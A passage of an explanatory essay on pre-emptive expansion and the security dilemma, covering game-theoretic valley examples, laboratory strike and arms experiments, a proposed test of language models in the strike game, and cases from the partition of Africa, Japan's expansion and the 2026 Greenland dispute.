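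Peaceable sides care more about avoiding the cost of taking. A side with a cost of 50 expects to lose 45 if it sends a threat but only 21 if it sends a friendly message. It can trust a friendly neighbour because the fairly tough sides have identified themselves by sending threats, so only one friendly message in nine comes from a side that will take. Overall, the valley stays empty 65% of the time, whereas without talk it never would.

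The method works only if greedy sides are rare. When the gain from being the only side to take is larger, more sides are greedy and posing as a friend is more rewarding. In this example, this kind of equilibrium is impossible if more than about 5% of sides are greedy. Even below that level, both sides may ignore the messages, and then everyone still takes.

Talk by a third party can do the reverse. Baliga and Sjöström imagine an extremist on one side who enjoys conflict and knows how willing his own people are to fight. They cite Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000, which they say helped start the Second Intifada. In the example in which half of all sides take, costs run from 0 to 5. A western extremist insults the easterners only if the westerners' cost is between about 2.7 and 3.4, a range in which they would otherwise have held back. The easterners understand that an insult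 means the westerners are about to move in, so they take the valley unless they are firmly peaceful. The westerners expect this and move in as well.

When the extremist keeps quiet, the easterners become suspicious too. Silence means that the westerners are either too peaceful for an insult to provoke them or so aggressive that they needed no encouragement. Ruling out westerners between these extremes raises the chance that the westerners will take to 63%, from 50% without an extremist. The chance that the valley stays empty falls from 25% to 13%.

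Both peoples would be better off if they both ignored the extremist, but neither can safely do so alone. But if actions are substitutes, extremists cannot set off this kind of fear. Pacifists may then prevent a conflict by persuading one side to back down.

### Concessions that a greedy side would not copy

A moderate side may do better with a concession than a promise. In Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), two trustworthy actors can reassure each other if trustworthy actors will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

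The numbers from the first valley tables show why. A side that takes the valley alone gains 2, and one that is left out loses 8. Taking the valley also subtracts 4 from a moderate side's payoff and 1 from a greedy side's. Suppose the westerners are moderate and think there is a 40% chance that the easterners are greedy. This is above their threshold of one third, so they will take the valley unless they learn something new.

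The easterners could pull down the only bridge between their town and the valley. Moderate easterners would lose 1 in timber and grazing. Greedy easterners would lose 3, because they would also have to wait longer to move in. If the westerners respond by staying out, the easterners can expect these results.

| | Keep the bridge; both sides take | Pull it down; the westerners stay out |
|---|---|---|
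| Moderate easterners | −4 | −1, if they also stay out |
| Greedy easterners | −1 | 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, if they then take the valley |

Moderate easterners pull down the bridge and greedy ones keep it, so the westerners can safely tell the two apart by whether the bridge is still there. A concession would work even if both types lost the same amount by making it, as long as that amount was between 2 and 4, because a moderate side gains 4 from peace while a greedy one gains only 2 from a successful trick. If the loss were less than 2, greedy easterners would make the concession too, so it would not show which type the westerners faced.

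The moderate easterners must also consider that the westerners may be greedy. If they think the chance of this is more than one third, they will not stay out of the valley even after pulling down the bridge, and the gesture fails. Giving up something they need for defence is even riskier. If they tore down part of their own wall, they would lose 12 instead of 8 if they were then left out of the valley, so they could make the gesture only if they thought the chance of a greedy neighbour was below 20%. A very frightened side may therefore be unable to make the concession that would calm its neighbour.

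Some scholars argue that peaceful states should always be able to find a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be credible but is safe enough to send. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in a laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects the model predicts.

### Sharing, dividing or leaving the valley empty

The two settlements could also agree on what to do with the valley. If they divide it, the border should leave each half easy to defend. Jervis thinks borders along rivers and mountains last longer, because neither side has to attack to feel safe and both can easily recognise the line. The shares should also match the two sides' strength. In the model from *The strategy and technology of conflict*, the risk of war rises if the shares match strength at first and the weaker side then grows a little stronger. It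 falls again once that side is strong enough that the other won't fight for its share.

A buffer zone keeps both sides out and works by slowing an attacker down, so it has to stay hard to cross. In 1903 Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan for its "non-conducting" qualities, meaning that it had few roads and no railways to carry a Russian army towards India. When Britain and Russia later divided Persia into spheres of influence, the Russians wanted assurances that Britain would not build threatening railways in its part. Both settlements would have to leave the valley without good roads and give up most of what it could produce. Jervis cautions that demilitarised zones are rarely deep enough to provide more than a warning, so each side must also be able to respond quickly.

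Inspection can provide that warning and relieve immediate fears, though it cannot show what the other side will want in ten years. It helps most when each side would hold back if it knew the other was doing the same. But inspecting weapons can also provoke an attack. Baliga and Sjöström describe a small country that may or may not have powerful weapons and faces a stronger country that may be either greedy or fearful. Suppose a greedy country would attack if it thought the chance of such weapons was below 30%, and a fearful one would attack if it thought the chance was above 60%. At 40%, neither attacks. If inspectors find weapons, a fearful country attacks, and if they find none, a greedy one does. The settlements may therefore be safer if inspectors count the farms and soldiers in the valley but do not inspect the armouries at home.

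Joint ownership would let both sides use the land. This arrangement is safest if cheating by one side costs the other little, but a collapse would do both great harm. In the 1970s Ethiopia asked for a guarantee that the neighbouring Territory of the Afars and Issas, now Djibouti, would not join a hostile alliance after independence. A spokesman for the territory answered that the railway between them was a sufficient guarantee, since the territory could not do without the revenue. The settlements might get similar reassurance from a mill that needs western water and eastern grain. They should not build one that either side could seize and run alone, since that would increase the gain from moving first.

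Shared benefits also give each side something to threaten. Charles de Gaulle won concessions from France's partners by threatening to break up the Common Market, and the settlement that needs the mill less could make similar demands. Jervis recommends dividing large exchanges into small ones, so that each side can check whether the other has kept its word before going further. If both settlements already have forts in the valley, they can each remove a tenth at a time. A side that cheats then gains only a small lead and puts the rest of the agreement at risk. The method fails if a single step, such as giving up the last tower above a ford, would decide who controls the valley.

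## Do people and language models behave as the theory predicts?

Laboratory experimenters can separate fear from greed by removing the rival's power to do harm. If people still attack, they must want something other than protection, but if they stop, fear probably motivated most of the earlier attacks.

### Striking first for no gain

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a simple game of this kind, and a follow-up study, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), describes the rules. Two strangers each received 1,500 yen and could press a button on a screen within about a minute. The first to press paid 100 yen, while the other lost 1,000 yen and could no longer press. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. Pressing could never earn a player anything, so ordinary greed was not a motive. A player might still press out of spite, to finish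 ahead of the other, or from fear that the other would press first.

Almost half of the players pressed the button when both players in a pair had one. When only one player in each pair had a button, one of 26 pressed it. With so few players, the true rate could be as high as 20%, still far below half.

Suppose that when both players press, each is equally likely to be first. If p is the chance that the other player will press, waiting costs 1,000p on average. Pressing costs 100 if the other player waits and an average of 550 if both press, or 100 + 450p overall. Fear of the other player therefore justifies pressing once p is above about 18%.

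If only spiteful players pressed, the risk would have been about 4%, and nobody would have had a good reason to be afraid. The frightened players must have overestimated how spiteful strangers were, or expected strangers to be frightened too. With half of the players pressing, the fear was justified, because waiting cost 500 yen on average and pressing cost 325. The players who waited anyway may have been more trusting, or they may have disliked hurting a stranger enough to give up 175 yen.

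There is other evidence that people overestimate spite. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let two players earn money over many rounds, and in any round either could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost all past earnings and most future ones, and could never retaliate. Across four versions of the game, they found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report that up to 80% of players in that game struck out of fear, although nobody gained any money by striking.

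This resembles the position of the two settlements when greedy neighbours are rare. But the players did not need the long chains of reasoning in Baliga and Sjöström's model. A player who thought that one stranger in five was nasty already had enough reason to press, so these results do not show that people can follow such a chain for 39 rounds, or even for three.

Later versions of the strike game had different stakes. In the 2017 study, which tested 176 students at Hokkaido University, the victim of a strike lost less. The loss was smaller still in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016). In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* (Liu, Song and Li, 2022), 140 Chinese students played for game coins worth a tenth of a yuan each. The table compares the four games when both players had a button. The third column of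 figures gives the result of the calculation above for each game's rules.

| Game | Cost of striking first | Victim's loss | Risk above which striking pays | Share who struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 100 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | Almost half |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 100 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 100 yen | 400 yen | 40% | About 40% |
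| Liu and colleagues | 10 coins | 100 coins | 10% | 57% |

Players struck most often in the two games where a small risk was enough to justify it, as the theory predicts. The other two games fit the theory less well, because players in the 2016 game struck twice as often as those in the 2017 game even though a slightly higher risk was needed to justify striking. This may be because Mifune and colleagues first had everyone rehearse winning, losing and peace, which could have made the danger feel more real. Even under the original rules, the rate was lower, at about 30%, in another experiment by Simunovic and colleagues. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people would strike elsewhere.

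Most players who struck in the 2017 game were making a mistake. Because only 19% of opponents struck, waiting cost 97 yen on average, while striking as insurance cost 139. Thirty percent of men struck, compared with 5% of women.

### A shield instead of a strike

Liu and colleagues also compared players whose opponents could strike with players whose opponents could not. In the first group 57% struck, compared with 32% in the second, a smaller difference than in 2013. On these figures, the threat to players in the first group accounts for less than half of their strikes.

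Some players who attacked harmless opponents may have been spiteful, but others may have misunderstood the game. The instructions asked players to protect their coins and described the button as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss, so someone who read them quickly might have imagined a danger that did not exist. Liu and colleagues had already excluded 11 people who had not read or understood the rules.

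The same students then played again with a second button that worked as a shield. Pressing it cost each player 10 coins and prevented any further attack. The person who pressed it lost as much as they would have from a successful strike, but the other player lost 10 coins instead of 100.

| | Opponent could strike | Opponent could not strike |
|---|---|---|
| Struck, with no shield available | 57% | 32% |
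| Struck, with a shield available | 13% | 17% |
| Used the shield | 46% | 11% |
| Did neither | 41% | 72% |

When players could use the shield, they struck armed opponents no more often than harmless ones. Most of the players who had attacked out of fear seem to have wanted safety, and they chose the less harmful way to get it when one was available. The westerners would have a similar choice if a wall at their own gate protected them as well as a fort in the valley and cost the same. If they still preferred the fort, the easterners would have some reason to doubt that fear was the motive.

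Liu and colleagues also asked players how worried they were that the other person would press, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 4.9 among those with an armed opponent and 1.9 among the rest, and more worried players were more likely to strike. But players answered after choosing, so some who had struck may have reported more worry to justify it.

### When groups face each other

Settlements and states decide as groups, and people might fear a group more than they fear one person. Mifune and colleagues tested this with 399 students, who played alone or in teams of three. The researchers expected players to strike more often against a team.

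That did not happen. Individuals struck about as often against a team as against another individual, and teams struck other teams at about the same rate. But teams facing one person struck about twice as often as individuals facing each other. A successful strike by the lone person cost each of the three team members 400 yen, while a strike by the team cost the person only 400 yen in total. Mifune and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may have frightened the teams. Or the teams may have assumed that anyone facing three people would be scared enough to strike first. If so, they were wrong, because individuals were no more likely to strike when they faced a team.

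All players had five minutes to decide before the game opened, and team members spent that time discussing what to do. The strikes were therefore not simply a panicked reaction to a countdown, and discussion did not calm the teams that faced one person.

The groups in these games had no history of conflict. In the 2017 experiment, students belonged to groups based only on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. They struck members of their own group and members of the other group at the same rate, 19.3%. Fear of strangers arose without hatred between the groups, and the trivial group labels did not increase it.

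In *Parochial reciprocity*, Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023) chose groups that already disliked each other. They recruited 973 supporters of the US Democratic Party to play in teams of three against Republicans. Each player had 100 units of money and could keep it, spend it to help the team, or spend it to help the team equally and also hurt the other side at no extra cost.

Every Democrat made two decisions, one for if the Republicans' choices could hurt the Democrats and one for if a computer cancelled that harm. Democrats spent an average of 22.5 units on the harmful option when they faced the threat and 16.6 when they didn't. The threat clearly mattered, but almost three quarters of the harmful spending remained without it.

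By contrast, Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2016), in *What Makes People Go to War?*, found full peace when they removed the threat. Columbus and colleagues point out that the other group in that experiment had no decision to make, whereas the Republicans in their own study still chose whether to do harm, even when the harm would not take effect. Democrats may have been responding to what they thought the Republicans wanted to do.

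Democrats' expectations of their own side mattered more than their expectations of Republicans. Those who expected fellow Democrats to do little harm spent about 13 units on harm themselves, and those who expected a lot spent about 27. When Republicans could do harm, Democrats' spending ranged only from 20 to 25 depending on how much harm they expected Republicans to do. In a settlement, fear might therefore spread partly because each family sees its neighbours preparing to move, whatever the people across the valley are doing.

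The game is a weak test of defence, however, because hurting the Republicans did not reduce the harm they could do. The extra 5.9 units therefore gave no protection, and look more like retaliation for an expected injury.

### Buying arms as insurance

Unlike the strike games, an experiment by Abbink and colleagues included an equivalent of the farms and forts that a settlement could build up over the years. The researchers paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could spend A$1 on a "token", which served as a weapon. Tokens earned no money and never wore out.

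A player could also spend A$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more tokens, the other player lost all earlier lottery earnings and 90% of later ones. If both had the same number, both suffered these losses, and if the striker had fewer, only the striker did.

The results were very different from what theory predicts for players who care only about money and know this about each other. Such players would never buy a token. Nobody would pay to strike in the last round, so nobody would need weapons for it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

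| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on tokens | Average in pairs that stayed peaceful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's tokens | 45% | A$7.22 | A$10.38 |
| Each player sees only their own tokens | 10% | A$7.60 | A$7.96 |
| One player starts half a token ahead, and both see | 70% | A$2.43 | A$3.17 |
| The same, with trade between the players | 27% | A$3.27 | A$3.63 |

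Buying tokens is the closest thing in these experiments to pre-emptive expansion, because it uses resources mainly to stay ahead of a possible threat. Abbink and colleagues asked players in the first two versions why they had bought tokens. Of the buyers, 82% said they wanted insurance or security, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to strike. People may prefer to give the kinder reason, but attacking would not have earned them any money.

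That insurance was expensive. In the version where players could see each other's tokens, peaceful pairs spent over 80% of the maximum possible on arms. Twelve of the 29 pairs bought tokens in every round and were still level at the end. They kept the peace, but each player was A$12 poorer than if neither had bought any.

The insurance also created danger when one player fell behind. One player gained a lead in 17 of those 29 pairs, and in 13 of the 17 somebody struck. Nine of them struck as soon as they were a token ahead. A strike could save money as well as remove a threat, since it cost A$1.50 once while keeping up with a rival cost A$1 a round. A player who expected the other to keep buying might have attacked just to stop paying. Such an attack is still a response to the rival's growth, but it is closer to preventive war than to a strike made for fear of an immediate attack.

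Hiding the tokens made strikes much rarer. Only three occurred, each between equally armed players, so all three ruined both sides. One striker admitted it had been a mistake. Players with a secret lead left their rivals alone because they did not know they were ahead. This fits the earlier warning that inspecting weapons can provoke an attack. Secrecy did not make players feel safe, though, since they spent about as much on tokens as before.

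The version with an unequal start also gives some evidence on whether a large lead discourages strikes. Nine of its 30 pairs stayed peaceful, and in seven of those nine the gap grew to at least one and a half tokens. Fifteen of the 21 strikes came when the players were only half a token apart. Abbink and colleagues conclude that a wide gap helped to preserve peace, much as Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model implies. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because nine players struck in the first round, before any pair could have reached a wide gap. Still, a narrow lead is dangerous because one more purchase could reverse it.

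Trade reduced strikes from 70% to 27%. In each round the two players bargained over A$7, and they split it equally almost 90% of the time. A player who struck gave up all later bargains, so striking cost far more. The bargaining may also have helped players to trust each other, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the money. Players still bought about as many tokens as they did without trade.

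### Fighting before the balance shifts

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the commitment problem without any fear of attack, because the rising player could make offers but never start a war.

The two players divided 10 tokens in a first stage and another 10 in a second. If the declining player chose to fight in either stage, the winner took all 20, and each player paid 5 for the war. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning at first, but only 30% later. Fighting early was therefore worth an average of

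0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11

By the second stage, war would be worth only 1 to the declining player, so the rising player would have no reason to offer much. The most the rising player could reliably give was all 10 in the first stage. That is less than the 11 that war was worth at that point, so the theory predicts that the declining player will always fight in the first stage.

In a second version, the declining player's early chance of winning was 70%. War was then worth 9, so an early offer of 9 or 10 was enough to keep the peace. A third version kept the chance at 80% but let the rising player make a binding promise about the second stage. The theory predicts no war in either of these versions.

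| Version | Predicted early wars | Actual early wars |
|---|---|---|
| Large shift in power, no binding promises | 100% | 57% |
| Smaller shift, no binding promises | 0% | 41% |
| Large shift, binding promises | 0% | 44% |

The choices of the 230 students in these versions shifted in the predicted direction, but much less than predicted. In the first version, 47% of declining players fought even when the rising player offered all of the first 10 tokens. In the second, 25% fought after the same offer, although fighting lost them a token on average.

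Some declining players accepted offers when the theory predicted they would fight, and others fought when it predicted they would accept. Some of those who accepted may have preferred 10 certain tokens to a gamble with only a slightly higher average. Ten tokens was also half of the total, which may have seemed fair. The decisions to fight are harder to explain, especially when the player had already received the largest possible offer.

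Binding promises prevented war more often when people promised enough. Rising players promised a total of less than 11 in 42% of cases, and 60% of these offers led to war. When the total was 11 or more, 32% still led to war. The westerners might therefore need the easterners to promise enough, as well as a court that could enforce those promises.

Without binding promises, rising players behaved as Fearon's account of the commitment problem suggests. In the first version, they offered an average of less than half a token out of 10 in the second stage. Declining players seem to have expected this, because announcements about the second stage had no measurable effect on whether they fought. Early wars became less common when Abbink and colleagues let players chat freely before each round or kept the same pairs together throughout. A very high cost of fighting almost eliminated early wars, but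 only if the rising player's first offer was large enough.

### From the laboratory to the valley

The stakes in all these games were small. In the 2017 strike game, players started with about nine US dollars, and a player who lost half of it was in no danger. The game's threshold depends on the ratio between the cost and the loss, so multiplying both by a million would not change it, but stakes that large would affect the players. People might take much greater care over a decision that could lead to war, and they might also be more frightened when they could lose their homes.

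Other features of the games probably exaggerate fear. In the strike game, players could not see each other preparing and could not respond after an attack. The westerners can at least post a lookout. The players were also strangers, and in most versions they could not talk or trade. They fought less in the versions where they could.

A successful striker, however, gained no land, workers or tokens. Greedy people would be more tempted to strike if they could capture real territory, and moderate people would then have more reason to fear them.

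Comparisons within an experiment are therefore a better guide than the rates themselves. Students changed their behaviour when Liu and colleagues gave them another way to protect themselves, so it is more reasonable to expect that a frightened settlement will take less if it has one too. We should not expect half of all frightened settlements to attack because half of the students in an experiment pressed a button. Even the comparison comes from a single experiment with 140 people.

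### The same test for language models

All of these players were people. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing but may not share people's fear of strangers or reluctance to hurt them. The results above therefore don't show how often a language model would strike or arm itself.

The experiments suggest a test for language models. A model could play the strike game against a rival that can strike and against one that cannot, with otherwise identical instructions. If it struck both equally often, fear of the rival could not explain its behaviour. Adding the shield would show whether a model that struck under threat would accept less harmful protection instead.

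Researchers would need to choose the wording as carefully as the payoffs. The 2017 experiment avoided words such as "attack", "defence" and "opponent", while Liu and colleagues told players to protect their coins. A language model might treat this instruction as an order to strike, so a high rate of strikes under that wording alone would be poor evidence of fear. Researchers would also need unfamiliar versions of the game, because a model may have learned the usual answer from published accounts.

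The choice of opponent also affects what a test of a language model can show. Two copies of one model, given the same instructions, may nearly always make the same choice. In the original strike game, two players who always chose alike would each lose nothing by waiting and an average of 550 yen by pressing. A model told that it was playing against its own copy would therefore have a good reason to wait, but its waiting would not show what it would do against a different model or a person.

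## How often have states expanded to keep a rival out?

Very few wars have begun because one side thought the other was about to attack. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states since 1816. He called a war pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon, and so acted from fear rather than greed. Only three qualified: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

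That is under 5% of the wars, whereas almost half of the students struck in the first strike game. The two figures measure different things, because Reiter's is a share of wars and the experimenters' is a share of people who had a chance to strike. But states do sometimes have such a chance and don't take it, and Reiter thinks one reason is that striking first would hurt them politically. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. They chose not to strike first, largely because they would need American help afterwards, whereas the students had no allies to lose.

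Preventive wars seem to be more common than pre-emptive ones. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* estimates that about 23 of the 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars (29%) were one or the other, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on the coding rules. If Reiter is right that pre-emptive wars are rare, most of these must have been preventive.

The share of wars that began from fear was between 15% and 18% from 1815 to 1900, and between 30% and 39% after 1945. States may not have become more fearful, since the share would also rise if they fought fewer wars of plain conquest after 1945, even if the number of wars begun from fear did not.

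Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the largest wars have typically begun when a leading military power feared a deep decline. But a list of wars leaves out the declining powers that stayed at peace. Britain, for example, let the United States overtake it around 1900 and gave way in several disputes instead of fighting. Counting the wars that began from fear of a growing rival therefore reveals very little about how often that fear leads to war.

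### Land that changes hands without a war

None of these counts would include the westerners' fort if the easterners let it stand. Standard lists of wars generally leave out fighting with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths, and lists of interstate wars include only wars between recognised states. European diplomats did not recognise most African kingdoms as states, so the conquest of nearly all of Africa barely appears in the interstate lists.

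Earlier scholars had concluded that conquest almost ended after 1975. In *Evolution of territorial conquest after 1945*, Dan Altman (2020) counted attempts to take territory and found that this is true of attempts to conquer whole states, but that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than people had thought. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. Altman calls such a seizure a fait accompli, because the other side must either accept the loss or start the fighting. Challengers have increasingly picked places where a seizure is less likely to provoke a war, such as land without people or a garrison.

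An earlier research note, *By fait accompli, not coercion*, lists 112 such seizures from 1918 to 2016. According to Dartmouth's Dickey Center, Altman's book *Taking Territory* draws on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, including failed ones.

These figures set a rough upper limit on one kind of pre-emptive expansion, since many of the seizures had other motives. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that the value of the land usually cannot explain why states have seized such small pieces of it since 1945. They think the seizures often originate with officers who want to be seen taking territory because it helps their careers. This motive fits neither of the two types in the models, which are driven by fear of a rival or desire for the land. There seems to be no count of seizures by motive, and finding out how often fear was behind them requires examining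 what the people who ordered them wrote and did.

### The partition of Africa

In 1880, European governments held Algeria, the far south of Africa and a string of coastal posts. By 1914 they controlled all of the continent except Ethiopia and Liberia.

King Leopold II of Belgium, one of the first to move, was plainly greedy. He wrote in 1877 that he did not want to miss "a slice of this magnificent African cake". From 1879 his agent, the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, built stations along the Congo. Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza, a French naval officer, got ahead of Stanley in 1880 by signing a treaty with a local king that gave France a claim to the north bank. The French parliament ratified the treaty in 1882, a few months after Britain occupied Egypt.

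British officials began to fear that France would shut British merchants out of West Africa. Percy Anderson of the Foreign Office wrote in June 1883 that Britain had to choose between "British protectorates, which would be unwelcome, and French protectorates, which would be fatal". In a protectorate, a stronger state controls a territory's foreign relations and often much else. The government sent a consul, Edward Hewett, to sign treaties along the coast. He secured much of the Niger delta, but reached Cameroon in July 1884 a few days after a German envoy had claimed it.

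In 1884 Germany claimed the coast of what is now Namibia. British officials worried that the Germans would join up with the Boers of the Transvaal and block the road from the Cape to the interior. To prevent this, Britain declared a protectorate over Bechuanaland, now Botswana, in 1885. Sir Hercules Robinson, the high commissioner at the Cape, saw no use for its northern part except as a road. He proposed to keep out foreign powers and adventurers while "doing as little as possible in the way of administration or settlement".

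Britain wanted to hold Egypt because of the Suez Canal, and Egypt depended on the Nile, so around 1889 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, decided to keep other powers away from the upper river. The British company that ran Uganda could not make a profit there and wanted to leave, so the government took over in 1894. French officials had in fact discussed damming the upper Nile to put pressure on Egypt, and in 1898 Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand reached Fashoda, on the White Nile, with about 150 men. General Kitchener arrived with a much larger force, and the French withdrew after some weeks in which war seemed possible.

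But Marchand was on the upper Nile because Britain was in Egypt. The French wanted to reopen the question of who should control Egypt, and the upper Nile was the best place they had found to put pressure on Britain. Britain's effort to protect the Suez Canal had thus helped create the threat on the Nile, as in a security dilemma. Salisbury knew how far such reasoning could go, and remarked that soldiers, if they had their way, would insist on "garrisoning the moon in order to protect us from Mars".

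In *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher argued that Britain expanded in Africa mainly for strategic reasons. On their account, British ministers saw little value in most of the land they took and cared mainly about the two sea routes to India, through Suez and round the Cape. They argued that local crises forced ministers to act, above all the Egyptian revolt that led to the occupation of 1882. The argument works well for Uganda and Bechuanaland but is much weaker for West Africa, which was not important to either route and where Anderson was thinking about trade.

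J. A. Hobson argued in *Imperialism* (1902) that investors with surplus capital drove imperial expansion. The gold mines of South Africa fit this argument, but most British overseas investment went to places such as the Americas, and very little went to tropical Africa. A version of the argument that stresses merchants fits the evidence better, because French tariffs could shut them out. Henri Brunschwig explained French expansion mainly by the wish to restore national prestige after the defeat by Prussia in 1871. French officers in West Africa also repeatedly advanced further than Paris had approved, and ministers found it embarrassing to give the land back.

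Bismarck's motives are the hardest of the leaders' to determine. He claimed four territories within about a year and then lost interest, telling an explorer in 1888 that "my map of Africa lies in Europe". Historians' explanations include an election, pressure from merchants, a plan to get closer to France by quarrelling with Britain, and fear that the chance to claim colonies was running out.

No single motive explains all this, but fear of exclusion best explains the hurry. The markets and the missionaries had been there for decades. In the 1880s each government began to see the others claiming land. Lord Rosebery, then foreign secretary, said in 1893 that Britain was "pegging out claims for the future". Even so, much of the fear was about lost trade rather than safety. A government that took land so its merchants could go on selling cotton there had a weaker claim to self-defence than Salisbury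 had on the Nile.

The governments also found ways to stop racing each other.

| Year | Parties | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1885 | The powers at the Berlin Conference | A power making a new claim on the coast had to notify the others; one that occupied coastal land had to keep some authority there |
| 1886 | Britain and Germany | A line across East Africa to Lake Victoria, with Britain to the north and Germany to the south |
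| 1890 | Britain and Germany | A free hand for Britain in Zanzibar and Uganda; the North Sea island of Heligoland for Germany |
| 1890 | Britain and France | British acceptance of French claims in Madagascar and the Sahara; French acceptance of the British position in Zanzibar |
| 1898 | Britain and France | Borders around the Niger |
| 1899 | Britain and France | The Nile basin closed to France, which kept the land to the west |

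These agreements worked somewhat like the boundary stone in the race for unowned land, since a line on a map was an easy way to claim land and the rival had accepted it. The powers fought no war with each other over these borders. War was easier to avoid because the land could be divided, none of it was close to Europe, and a government that gave way in one place could ask for compensation in another.

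Africans had no say in the partition, and it clearly made millions of them much less safe, whether or not it made the powers safer. An empty valley is a poor comparison for a continent where well over 100 million people lived, and "keeping France out" meant conquering them. At Omdurman, a few weeks before the meeting at Fashoda, Kitchener's army killed at least 10,000 Sudanese and lost about 50 men.

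### Japan's widening perimeter

In December 1890, Prime Minister Yamagata Aritomo told Japan's first parliament that the country had to protect its own borders, which he called the line of sovereignty, and a line of advantage beyond them. The second line ran through Korea. Russia was about to start building a railway to the Pacific, and Yamagata feared that Russia or another power would take Korea.

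Japan fought China over Korea in 1894 and Russia in 1904, won both wars, and annexed Korea in 1910. Korea now lay inside the line of sovereignty, so the line of advantage moved to Manchuria, where Japan had taken over a Russian railway and naval base. In 1931 Japanese officers seized the rest of Manchuria without waiting for approval from Tokyo. The Soviet Union then greatly strengthened its army along the long new border. Japanese officers next wanted buffers in Inner Mongolia and northern China, and in 1937 a clash near Beijing grew into a full war.

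Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) describes a group of officers who concluded from Germany's defeat in 1918 that Japan must be able to fight a long war from its own resources. But the war in China used up fuel and steel faster than the territories they conquered could supply them, and Japan came to depend more on the United States, which sold it about 80% of its oil. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off the oil. Tojo Hideki, by then prime minister, warned in November that in two years "we will have no petroleum for military use", and Japan's leaders chose to attack while they still had some.

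By August 1945 about three million Japanese and many more Chinese had died. Japan had lost everything it had taken since 1894, and Soviet troops were in Manchuria and northern Korea, which Japan's defensive perimeter was meant to keep out of Russian hands.

Japan's original fear was reasonable. Russia did occupy Manchuria in 1900, and if Japan had stopped with a protectorate over Korea, historians might now cite it as a defensive success for Japan, though not for the Koreans. Each later step was harder to justify, because the danger it was meant to address came largely from the step before. Throughout, many Japanese leaders also wanted markets, land for settlers and equality with the Western empires. Japan's expansion shows how far pre-emptive expansion can go when every gain needs protection, but we can't infer from one case how often that happens.

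### Greenland

In January 2026, President Donald Trump said that if the United States did not take over Greenland, Russia or China would. Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, an American ally. According to Outlook India's *Denmark Rejects Trump's Claim US Has Secured Greenland, Says Island Remains Danish*, Trump threatened to use military force and announced extra tariffs on eight European countries that opposed the plan.

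Russia and China posed some threat to Greenland, though much less than Trump suggested. Russia keeps its largest fleet in the Arctic, and the shortest path for missiles between Russia and the United States runs over the far north. Chinese companies have tried to invest in Greenland's mines and airports, and in 2018 Denmark put its own money into the airports, partly to keep a Chinese builder out. But an invasion would have meant war with NATO, which includes both Denmark and the United States. A more plausible worry was that Greenland might one day become independent and turn to China for money.

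Owning Greenland would have added little protection. A 1951 agreement already gave the United States wide rights to station forces there. The United States had thousands of troops on the island during the Cold War and later chose to cut them to a couple of hundred. The threat to take Greenland also damaged the alliance that was defending it. Eight countries warned of a "dangerous downward spiral", and the European Union discussed economic countermeasures.

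On 22 September the three governments signed an update to the 1951 agreement. It gives the United States more room to expand its base at Pituffik and allows two more defence areas, at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, without any transfer of sovereignty, according to Hindustan Times' *'Trump hasn't got Greenland'*. Two of its terms deal directly with the feared rivals. Only NATO members may set up military bases in Greenland, and the agreement stays in force if Greenland becomes independent, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh's *Đan Mạch thông qua thỏa thuận an ninh với Mỹ và Greenland*. It also restricts investment from countries the parties regard as security threats.

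Denmark's parliament approved the agreement by 109 votes to none. In Greenland's parliament, 16 members voted for it, none voted against and seven abstained, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Greenland thông qua thỏa thuận an ninh với Đan Mạch và Mỹ*. Some Greenlanders hoped it would end the pressure from Washington, while others were uneasy about more American soldiers.

The outcome helps show motives because it offers the United States a way to keep Russia and China out without acquiring the land. A government that feared only those two countries should have been content with that, and Trump did drop the threats. Yet he had told the New York Times in January that ownership was "psychologically needed for success". After the signing he still told reporters that "we got Greenland", and added that it was three times the size of Texas, which has no bearing on what Russia might do. Fear of rivals,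 which probably explains why American officials wanted more bases, does not explain why Trump wanted the island.

### Artificial islands in the South China Sea

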